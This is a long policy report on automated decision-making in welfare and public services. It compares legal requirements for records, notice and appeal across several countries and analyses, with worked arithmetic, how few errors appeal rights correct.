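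The ministry also had the data to notice the pattern. The Ministry of Social Development's *Food grants and budgeting obligations* (2024) counts food grant refusals by quarter and by recorded reason. Any such count depends on the reason codes, so wrong codes distort the statistics as well as the letters.

It is still unclear how many of the 8,000 refusals were wrong. The ministry told 1News that a wrong code does not mean the decision was wrong. However, Waatea News' *Food Help Failure* (2026), citing the broadcaster RNZ, reports that the ministry acknowledged wrongly declining some applications because staff had used incorrect information. The code doesn't show whether a refusal was right, so to estimate the number of errors, someone would have to decide a sample of the cases again using the application forms, case notes and any recordings of the calls.

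### What record-keeping costs

A record detailed enough to replay Elena's suspension contains her wages, her address and a suspicion that she committed fraud. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can do serious harm if they leak, and may attract interest from police or surveillance programmes. An agency should restrict who can open the records and check who does, which the Chicago police did not do with their risk scores.

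Deleting records early protects privacy but can leave people unable to defend themselves, like the Robodebt recipients who no longer had their payslips. An agency should keep the record at least until the deadlines for challenging the decision and for reclaiming the money have both passed.

A hash chain makes deletion harder, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The agency can instead store the payslips elsewhere and put only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a payslip without affecting the chain, and if Elena later produces her own copy, the agency can compare fingerprints to check whether it is the same file. Short facts, such as dates of birth, need more protection. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone with the fingerprint of a bare date could work out the date in moments by trying them all.

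Keeping records also changes how staff behave. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful with customers' details. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

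The survey participants were recruited online from many industries and countries, and most had five years' experience or less. The survey therefore shows that evasion happens in practice, but not how common it is among benefits officials. Only 18 per cent of participants worried that someone might reuse their records for another purpose.

A hash chain with an outside copy of the fingerprints would expose the bulk changes before the audit, but not an official who ticks "payslip checked" without looking. The agency could compare the tick with a log of which files she opened, but opening a file doesn't prove she read it, and tracking her every click would add to the surveillance of staff. A less intrusive check would be to have someone else compare the recorded reasons with the payslips for 50 randomly chosen suspensions each month.

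## Which laws require records, notice and a right of challenge, and are they followed?

Elena, the fictional cleaner in the last section, lost her payment because her employer had reported the same wage twice. To correct this, she needs the agency to keep the payroll figure, tell her about it and consider her reply. Which of these steps the law requires depends on where she lives.

| | What public bodies must keep or publish | What an affected person can demand | Who enforces it |
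|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Logs and an assessment of the effects on rights, for high-risk AI from December 2027 | Safeguards against fully automated decisions, and an explanation | Data protection and AI regulators, courts |
| Canada | An impact assessment before a federal system starts | Notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision | The Treasury Board; courts can review the decision |
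| United States | Federal data-matching agreements and lists of AI uses | Notice and a hearing, sometimes before the payment stops | Courts, and the White House budget office for AI |
| United Kingdom | A public record of each significant tool in central government | Human intervention in a fully automated decision | The data protection regulator and courts, but not for the public record |
| Australia | Operational information and, from 10 December 2026, a description in the privacy policy | Reasons and review under the law for each payment | The information commissioner, tribunals and courts |

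### The European Union's two laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract with her requires it, or a law authorises it. Benefits agencies usually need a law that authorises the decision, and that law must include suitable safeguards. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can give her side, contest the result and insist that a human look at her case. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

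An official looked at a score summary for two minutes before suspending Elena's payment, so her agency could argue that software didn't make the decision alone. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. Elena would still have to show that officials usually followed the score, and her agency holds the files that could prove this.

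The EU's AI Act is more specific about records. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and five of its articles matter most here:

- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically while it runs.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the agency to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The agency must also tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.
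- Article 27 requires a public body to assess, before it first uses the system, whom it could harm, who will supervise it and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the regulator.
- Article 86 lets a person whom a decision significantly harms ask the agency what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Six months is a short minimum for a benefits agency. Under Robodebt, people received letters asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. An agency that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before such a dispute. Other laws may require agencies to keep logs longer.

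The AI Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Elena's score adds up points that officials chose, so it would probably fall outside the Act, as would Robodebt's averaging.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that suppliers needed were not ready. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply, so the oldest systems may be the last to get proper logs.

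### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction from the Treasury Board to federal departments, not an Act of Parliament. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. In *Is This Not Enough?*, a study of visa software, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) counted 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it. The answers carry points, and the total places the system at one of four levels.

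| Level | Share of possible impact points | Expected effect | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A human |

The requirements get stricter at higher levels. Even a Level II system needs peer review, basic bias testing, quarterly reviews, and ways for humans to override it and for people to challenge its results.

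If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, its system's impact score is reduced by 15 per cent. A system with 55 per cent of the impact points would then drop from Level III to Level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. The reduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

At every level, the department must tell people about the automation, explain the decision and say how to challenge it. The Treasury Board supervises compliance, and there is no separate regulator. Someone like Elena could ask a court to review the decision about her under ordinary administrative law, but the directive gives her no right to compensation.

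### American hearings, data matches and the budget office

In the United States, the strongest protection comes from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not end welfare payments before giving the recipient a hearing. The state had to give recipients timely notice with reasons and let them present their case in person and question witnesses. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result.

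The court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), allowing the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing. Judges now decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

Suppose an agency stops 10,000 payments a year and 2,000 of the decisions are wrong. Sending each person a letter that gives them 30 days to reply would cost $300,000 and prevent 1,500 of the mistakes, or $200 per mistake. Full hearings for everyone would cost $5 million and prevent 1,700, so each of the 200 additional mistakes prevented would cost $23,500. Judges don't do this arithmetic, but it shows why they might require the letter and not the hearing, and why evidence of a high error rate can win claimants better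 procedures.

A separate law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, covers data matches. When a benefits match uses federal records, the bodies involved must sign a written agreement, and the federal agency must publish a notice of the match. The agency generally may not cut or stop a benefit until it has independently checked the information, told the person what it found and given them time to respond, usually 30 days. Elena would have had a month to point out the duplicate wage. The rule is meant to prevent what happened in Britain, where the tax authority stopped child benefit on the basis of flight records before making enquiries. But the Act does not cover a state that compares only its own records.

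An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers newer tools. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or access to services. Federal agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, train staff, arrange human oversight and offer affected people a human review or appeal. Otherwise they had to stop using the system or get a waiver from their own chief AI officer. Agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses.

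The 2024 version also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but the current one dropped that requirement. Someone who doesn't know AI was involved is unlikely to ask for a review of its role. The memorandum doesn't bind state governments, which ran the failed systems in Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho.

### Britain moves from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation can now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect a person, if it informs that person and lets them respond, involve a human and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive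 information such as health records.

The safeguards depend on whether software made the decision alone. HMRC denied that software had done so when it suspended child benefit, because its staff carried out each suspension. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office weakens that defence. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the guidance requires the human to have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. HMRC's staff could have declined to suspend a payment, but at that point they had little information beyond the match.

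Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon (2026), another law firm, expected the code by the end of the year.

Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* warned that ministers could exempt automated systems from the safeguards whatever the risk. The group also objected to ending the duty on police to log why they open personal data in automated systems. The final Act ended that duty. Police must still log when someone opened a file and, where possible, who it was, but an inspector looking for misuse most needs the reason.

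Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced a separate bill that would require public authorities to complete impact assessments and adopt transparency standards (UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*). The government replied that its own data reforms and the existing Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard were enough, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. Under that standard, central departments publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The standard is government policy, not legislation, so no regulator can penalise a department that ignores it.

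### Australia's unfinished framework

In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, independent MP Kate Chaney said the government had accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's proposals for a legal framework and a monitoring body for automated decisions. Three years later, she said, it had carried out neither.

The Australian government consulted the public on reform from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, four ministers and two assistant ministers promised a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies (the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*). The Attorney-General will lead the work, but the announcement gave no timetable. On 5 November, when the Centre for Public Integrity, a research institute, published *Computer Says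 No*, there was still no date for a draft (Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*). The report called for compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent body with power to investigate them.

Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists the bill's main rules. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, tell people when software has made a decision about them, and explain the result. For high-risk uses, a human would need the power to override the system. The bill would forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. It would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit the systems.

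Kate Chaney MP's strongest argument is that Australia fixes automated systems one at a time. The government offered a partial remedy for the aged care tool only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate vote. *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), on Chaney's website, calls this damage control that leaves other agencies untouched. Organisations for older and disabled people support the idea of common safeguards.

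In her survey, more than 80 per cent of respondents said they were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. This is weaker evidence, because the respondents came from her own electorate and people who answer a politician's survey on this subject are probably more worried than most.

Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, but she disagrees with the government over whether binding rules should come first. The government says it wants automated decisions to be fair, accurate and transparent. A general law takes time to prepare because it must fit the many statutes under which agencies already automate, but while preparing it, the government has passed another statute that allows more automation. In November, Chaney's bill was still before the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

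### Automated judgments about disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. The government's bill to control its cost passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and the House the next day, and became law on 20 August, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026). Among many other changes, it lets software make decisions for the scheme.

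Some of these decisions require judgment. Checking whether an invoice for a wheelchair cushion is below the price limit needs only arithmetic, but deciding whether a man with a brain injury needs someone with him overnight means weighing his seizures, his sister's health and what happened the last time he was alone. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Under an express power like this, a person can no longer challenge an automated decision on the ground that the law required a human to exercise the discretion.

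The government's first argument is financial. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) warns that the scheme is growing faster than anyone foresaw in 2013, which threatens its long-term future. The government's stated aim for the automation was to handle "low-value, routine claims" that meet clearly defined criteria. Paying these claims faster would also help participants.

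Critics replied that the power was much wider than that aim. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher argued in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) that the bill would let software decide who could join the scheme and what support they needed. They did not object to automating simple calculations. The Human Technology Institute (2026), where both work, also objected in its submission of 29 May to what it called "hidden limitations on internal and external review".

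Under the bill as introduced, a person could not ask for an automated decision to go through the usual internal review by a more senior official. The head of the agency could replace the decision but would not have to. Santow and Sacher pointed out that similar powers in immigration law are used only in highly exceptional circumstances. If the software wrongly refused overnight care to 500 people, this discretionary power would be a poor substitute for reviewing each case.

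These criticisms predate two sets of amendments. The House agreed to the first on 1 July, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says they were meant to strengthen safeguards for participants. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) says the government agreed to more in August after further feedback. Some of the faults Santow and Sacher found in June may therefore no longer be in the law. In an article campaigning against the law, written after the vote, Weisenberger made the much broader claim that it "removes the right of appeal".

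### Four agencies out of 23

The Freedom of Information Act 1982 requires Australian agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025, staff of the Australian Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, checked whether 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions were doing so. They read the agencies' websites, their statements about AI and the other information they had to publish.

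IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four agencies disclosed that they used automated decisions: the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments of veterans' affairs and health. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without saying whether they used them, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on when and how to automate decisions.

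Four of the 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions (17 per cent) disclosed that they do so, but the compliance rate may be higher because some of the others may not use that power. The reviewers found outside evidence of automation at two more agencies. The compliance rate is therefore between 17 per cent, if all 23 agencies automate decisions, and two-thirds, if only these six do. Nobody outside government can tell where in that range the true rate lies, which is a good reason for a public list.

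In one of the review's examples, an agency declared that it did not use AI without human oversight, but the notes to its own regulations confirmed that software calculated the fees in its online portal. The declaration could be true, because a fee calculator isn't AI, but a customer reading it would probably conclude that a person had worked out her bill.

Disclosing that automation is used is also an easy standard to meet. The health department met it, though the Ombudsman later criticised how little the department had explained about its aged care tool. The Department of Veterans' Affairs did better than most, listing the services in which it might automate decisions and the laws that allowed it to do so.

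Tydd asked agencies to publish a list of their automated decisions with examples, and promised to revise her guidelines to expressly include automation. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act separately requires privacy policies to describe the significant decisions that software makes alone or substantially informs, and the kinds of personal information it uses. Organisations that don't comply may face civil penalties, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) says the duty also covers federal agencies. Elena could learn from such a policy that her agency scores claims for fraud, but not that a score had led to the suspension of her own payment, or which payroll figure was wrong.

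### What public registers leave out

Registers collect these disclosures in one place, but they help only if agencies fill them in. Britain made its transparency standard compulsory for central departments in 2024. According to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, those departments and other public bodies had published just 33 records by January 2025. The number has grown since.

The Dutch figures are more useful because an auditor asked agencies directly. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government bodies, which reported 433 AI systems in use or under trial. Only about 5 per cent of these were in the national algorithm register, which the government had promoted as a response to the childcare benefit scandal. Registration was still voluntary, and some of the systems were only experiments.

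Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries from 42 organisations. They counted the answers in fields such as developer, users and status, then sorted the descriptions by what they revealed about the technology, the office routine around it and the judgment left to staff. One researcher did the first sorting and the others discussed it, but they did not measure how often they agreed. The study is good evidence of what the register contains, but its judgments about tone are therefore open to dispute.

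The register usually omitted information that matters for correcting an error. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how staff learned to interpret the output or what happened when it was wrong. The border agency's SSAName3 scores and ranks possible matches to help flag high-risk travellers. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system listed, but its entry barely mentions how officers check a match.

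Government employees are the intended users of 86 per cent of the systems in the study, but that figure does not measure how many systems affect the public. For example, an officer is the user of a tool that ranks travellers, and the traveller bears the consequences of a wrong match.

Some systems are missing from the register altogether. Canada's immigration department has used Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications so that officers can process them faster, but no entry bears its name. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI. Even with a spreadsheet, though, an officer can miss evidence that would have changed the decision. Lawyers complained that refusals became generic and seemed unrelated to the evidence applicants had sent.

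Das and colleagues also cite a count by Western University's Starling Centre, which found published government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, because the directive covers only certain decisions. A fairer test would check whether each tool that the directive clearly covers has a published assessment. To test the register, someone could list the systems named in contracts, court files and news reports and count how many have an entry. If 30 out of 50 did, the register would be missing two in five of the systems that outsiders had found.

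### A visa system with published paperwork

The same immigration department did publish an assessment for its other well-known tool, which sorts temporary visa applications into tiers by complexity. The tool can approve eligibility for simple applications but cannot refuse anyone. An officer makes every final decision without seeing the tool's analysis, which should keep a low ranking from influencing the officer.

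Das and colleagues compared this assessment, and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council, with what applicants said online. They collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit and used software to sort them into 42 groups by subject. Three groups concerned temporary visas, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts in them, about 5 per cent of the total.

In its official documents, the department rated the tool at Level II and judged that it would have "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. The department chose a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, because this was easier to explain than more complex models. It also reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides. However, it had not published many of the supporting documents, so outsiders could not check its claims against them.

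Applicants could not use any of this to understand a decision. One post described a man who was refused a transit visa partly because his finances were "insufficient", although he had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared bank balances and asked whether an American visa or a different passport would help. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused permission to visit asked whether applying again would hurt their chances. People waiting for an answer compared their experiences with the official processing time, which had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

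None of this shows that the sorting tool caused a refusal or a delay. Officers make all the refusals, people with bad experiences are more likely to post, and Reddit users are not typical of visa applicants. The study makes a stronger point about the questionnaire, in which only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation and the department counted a reversible decision as a moderate harm. A visa that arrives after the baby is born reverses the refusal, but the parents have still missed the birth. To find out whether the tool adds to such delays, the department could publish waiting times by tier and nationality from before and after it introduced the tool.

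## How many errors does a right of appeal correct?

A right of appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person it harms understands the notice, appeals and wins. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is therefore a product:

share corrected = n × a × w

Here n is the chance that a wrongly treated person gets a notice she understands, a is the chance that she then appeals, and w is the chance that her appeal succeeds.

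Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions. If 70 per cent of the people affected understand their notice, 7,000 of them know they have something to challenge. If 12 per cent of those appeal, the tribunal receives 840 appeals, and if 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, 672 people get the right result. Appeals have corrected less than 7 per cent of the errors, even though four out of five appellants won.

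The smallest of the three factors has the most room for improvement. The table shows the effect of raising one factor by ten percentage points while the others stay the same.

| Change | Errors corrected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 672 |
| 80% understand their notice, up from 70% | 768 |
| 22% appeal, up from 12% | 1,232 |
| 90% win, up from 80% | 756 |

The factors affect one another, since a clearer notice also encourages people to appeal and helps them argue their case. Agencies seldom measure how many people understand their notices. In the Robodebt pilots, about 40 per cent of people contacted the department after it wrote to them, but some of them may not have understood the letter.

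### Why appeal rates and success rates mislead

An agency cannot infer from a small number of appeals that it makes few mistakes, because many people who are wrongly refused may not appeal. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 500 people, of whom 60 per cent appeal, and the second wrongly refuses 5,000, of whom 6 per cent appeal. Each receives 300 appeals from people it wrongly refused, although the second makes ten times as many errors.

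Critics can overestimate an agency's error rate if they infer it from the share of appeals that succeed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. Of the people refused, 200 with valid claims and 50 without them appeal. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, 80 per cent of appeals succeed, although only 10 per cent of the refusals were wrong.

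To estimate its real error rate, an agency has to take a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed, and decide them again.

### Disability benefit appeals in Britain

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in Britain with the extra costs of a disability. Figures on PIP appeals show how many people get through an appeal process, and how much any rate calculated from them depends on the denominator. They don't measure the errors of an algorithm, because an official decides each claim after an assessment.

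In January to March 2026, claimants won 60 per cent of the benefit appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). The figure covers all social security benefits, though Personal Independence Payment (PIP) accounts for most new appeals. But tribunals overturned only 3 per cent of initial PIP decisions at a hearing, according to the DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026).

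The 60 per cent is a share of appeals heard, while the 3 per cent is a share of all initial decisions after an assessment, including those that claimants were happy with. Neither is an error rate, although a minister could quote the lower figure as proof of good decisions and a campaigner the higher one as proof of bad ones.

Many claimants drop out before a hearing. To appeal, they must first ask the department for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration. Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of these reviews changed the award in the quarter to April 2026. The DWP's statistics show that 34 per cent of completed reviews of initial decisions led to an appeal. The two rates cover different periods, but together they suggest that of every 100 people who complete a review, at least 40 get no change and do not appeal. Some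 of them will have accepted that the department was right, and others will have given up.

The department also changes many decisions after an appeal begins but before the hearing. It did so in the claimant's favour in 19 per cent of appeals against initial decisions and 45 per cent of appeals against decisions to alter or end an existing award. It had already reviewed these decisions once, so the second figure suggests that its internal reviews miss many errors, although some claimants may have sent new evidence after the review.

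The wait for an appeal has reached about eight months. Tribunals received 45,000 benefit appeals in the first quarter of 2026 and dealt with 28,000. In the next quarter, new appeals were 55 per cent higher than a year earlier, while completed appeals rose by only 9 per cent, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026). A longer wait may discourage people from appealing.

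### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage lets older and disabled Americans receive their public health insurance through private companies, which can require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, analysed the figures insurers reported to the government for 2023. Insurers refused 3.2 million of almost 50 million requests for approval in whole or in part. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

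That makes about 306,000 successful appeals, or 9.6 per cent of all refusals. Because this percentage includes correct refusals in the denominator, it is not the share of errors corrected. That share could be anywhere from about a tenth, if everyone who didn't appeal had a good case, to 100 per cent, if only the successful appellants did.

Federal health inspectors narrowed that range by reviewing a random sample of refusals made by 15 large insurers in 2019. They reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share applied in 2023, about 416,000 refusals were wrong, and successful appeals would have corrected up to three-quarters of them. The true proportion is probably lower, because an appeal can succeed after a doctor sends a missing document, even if the original refusal was right on the papers the insurer had.

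Patients suing the insurer UnitedHealth claimed that nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, had an error rate of 90 per cent. They based this on the share of refusals reversed on appeal, and also claimed that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. Even if both figures are right, the first shows only that the few who appealed usually won. The second is the patients' stronger point, because at those rates appeals would reverse fewer than two refusals in every thousand.

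### South Africa: an appeal that repeats the check

In South Africa, the appeal itself was the problem. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays about 8 million people R370 (about US$23) a month. To qualify, a person must have no more than R624 a month in income or financial support.

From April 2022 people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked the banks how much money had come into their account. If the two checks disagreed, SASSA used the bank's figure.

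Suppose Thandi has no income, but her brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check finds the R700, which is above the limit, and the agency refuses the grant. Thandi has 90 days to appeal, again only online. The regulations forbid her to submit any evidence that was not in her application, and the application form had no place for her brother's message about the medicine. The appeal tribunal therefore sees the same R700 and refuses her too.

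Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules in July 2023. In Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. Judge Twala held that:

- applicants must be able to apply at the agency's offices as well as online;
- "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive;
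- the regulations authorising the database and bank checks were unconstitutional;
- applicants may submit new evidence on appeal, a change he made by deleting the word "not" from the regulation.

He also found that the agency acted unlawfully by failing each month to pay between 10 and 15 per cent of the people it had approved. But he rejected the challenge to the questions on the application form, because the agency could reasonably ask about gifts as long as it did not count them as income.

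Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people remained listed long after they had stopped studying or claiming unemployment insurance. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate by university researchers that outdated data led the agency to reject about 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The government wanted applicants to keep their own entries up to date. Twala called this absurd because the databases belonged to the government.

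His finding that officials used the checks for the "ulterior purpose" of excluding eligible people is more debatable. The government had a motive, because it had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients while accepting that 18.3 million people might qualify. But the Treasury also had a legitimate reason to check eligibility before paying a grant to millions of people.

Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, after new regulations introduced a digital process and reduced the income limit from R595 to R350. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the digital process, but the lower limit also contributed. The limit rose to R624 later that year, after another lawsuit.

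The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, counsel for the two organisations, told the judges that people lodged a million appeals a month and lost 99 per cent of them. Brickhill also said that, by some accounts, the databases wrongly excluded as many as 33 per cent of applicants. These figures are claims made in argument, not official statistics.

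If he is right, about 10,000 appeals succeed each month. If a third of the appellants were eligible and all the successful appeals were theirs, then w, the chance that a wrongly refused person wins, is only 3 per cent. Another explanation is that almost all the appellants are ineligible, since an online appeal costs little. The success rate can't show which explanation is correct, because a tribunal that uses the agency's own data will usually reach the agency's result whether or not the data are right.

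GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that government counsel conceded that outdated records could wrongly exclude people but said applicants could have the information corrected and appeal. He warned that replacing automation with human checks for 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The number of applicants is a good reason to automate the first decision, but a weaker reason to require everyone to apply online. Brickhill pointed out that the order only gave new applicants another way to apply. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an agency office. The government replied that some offices had self-service kiosks, but Brickhill said they were not available nationwide.

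Treasury counsel also estimated that the changes would cost up to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. That estimate is relevant to how generous the grant should be, but much less so to whether Thandi may explain a deposit. The government had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow and should allow new evidence.

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal there normally suspends the order under challenge, so the government can keep its rules until the court decides. Applicants the agency has refused go without the grant in the meantime.

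### Tennessee: losing coverage without a hearing

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, began using a new computer system in 2019 to decide who remained eligible for public health insurance. Deloitte built the system, which reportedly cost more than $400 million. In March 2020 a group of adults and children who had lost their coverage sued the state in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, which became a class action.

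In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had violated the federal Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to press accounts of the judgment, the software often failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and made the wrong decision about their eligibility. Crenshaw wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get coverage they are entitled to.

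The plaintiffs also objected that TennCare could close an appeal without a hearing if it thought the person had not raised a valid factual dispute. A state has some reason to do this, because a hearing can't help someone who accepts all the facts and only dislikes the law. But a mother whose child lost coverage because the software put him in the wrong household can dispute the error only if she knows about it. If the letter says only that he no longer qualifies, she may write back that he is ill and needs his medicine, which doesn't identify the mistake.

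If screening allowed only 60 per cent of the 840 appeals in the first example to reach a hearing, and 80 per cent of those succeeded, appeals would correct 403 of the 10,000 errors instead of 672. Screening would probably exclude many people who had received the worst notices.

### Carney's test of the Australian reforms

If one faulty rule causes all 10,000 errors, a single ruling could in principle correct them all. Somebody is likely to win such a ruling, but getting the agency to apply it to everyone else is harder. Each wrongly treated person in the first example has a 6.72 per cent chance of having the error corrected on appeal. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one person out of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.9328¹⁰⁰, or 99.9 per cent.

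Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, examines whether Australia's reforms have made that more likely. Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, imagines that the government introduces another flawed automated scheme and asks four questions:

1. How would people discover that automation might be to blame?
2. How could they have their decisions reviewed?
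3. How would one person's review lead to action on the whole scheme?
4. Would the government necessarily fix a flaw once it had come to light?

He concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but have done little to prevent or repair errors that affect everyone. He wants new regulators and more active oversight of government automation, so that correcting errors doesn't depend on individual complaints.

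Only four of the 23 Australian agencies with power to automate decisions disclosed in 2025 that they did so, which supports his concern about discovery.

The old tribunal's successor must publish its significant decisions, which helps later claimants find winning arguments. But publication doesn't oblige the agency to reopen the cases of people who never appealed, so an agency could still do what the Robodebt department did and correct only the debts of people who won.

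Carney may judge individual appeals too favourably. A right of appeal can be legally adequate and still correct few errors if people don't use it. The 989 requests for review in aged care, for example, don't show how many other people had good grounds to ask but didn't.

### Designing appeals that correct more errors

Continuing a payment during an appeal protects people who can't afford to wait, and it may persuade more of them to appeal. American Medicaid rules generally let people keep their coverage if they ask for a hearing before the coverage ends, although a state may try to recover the cost if they lose.

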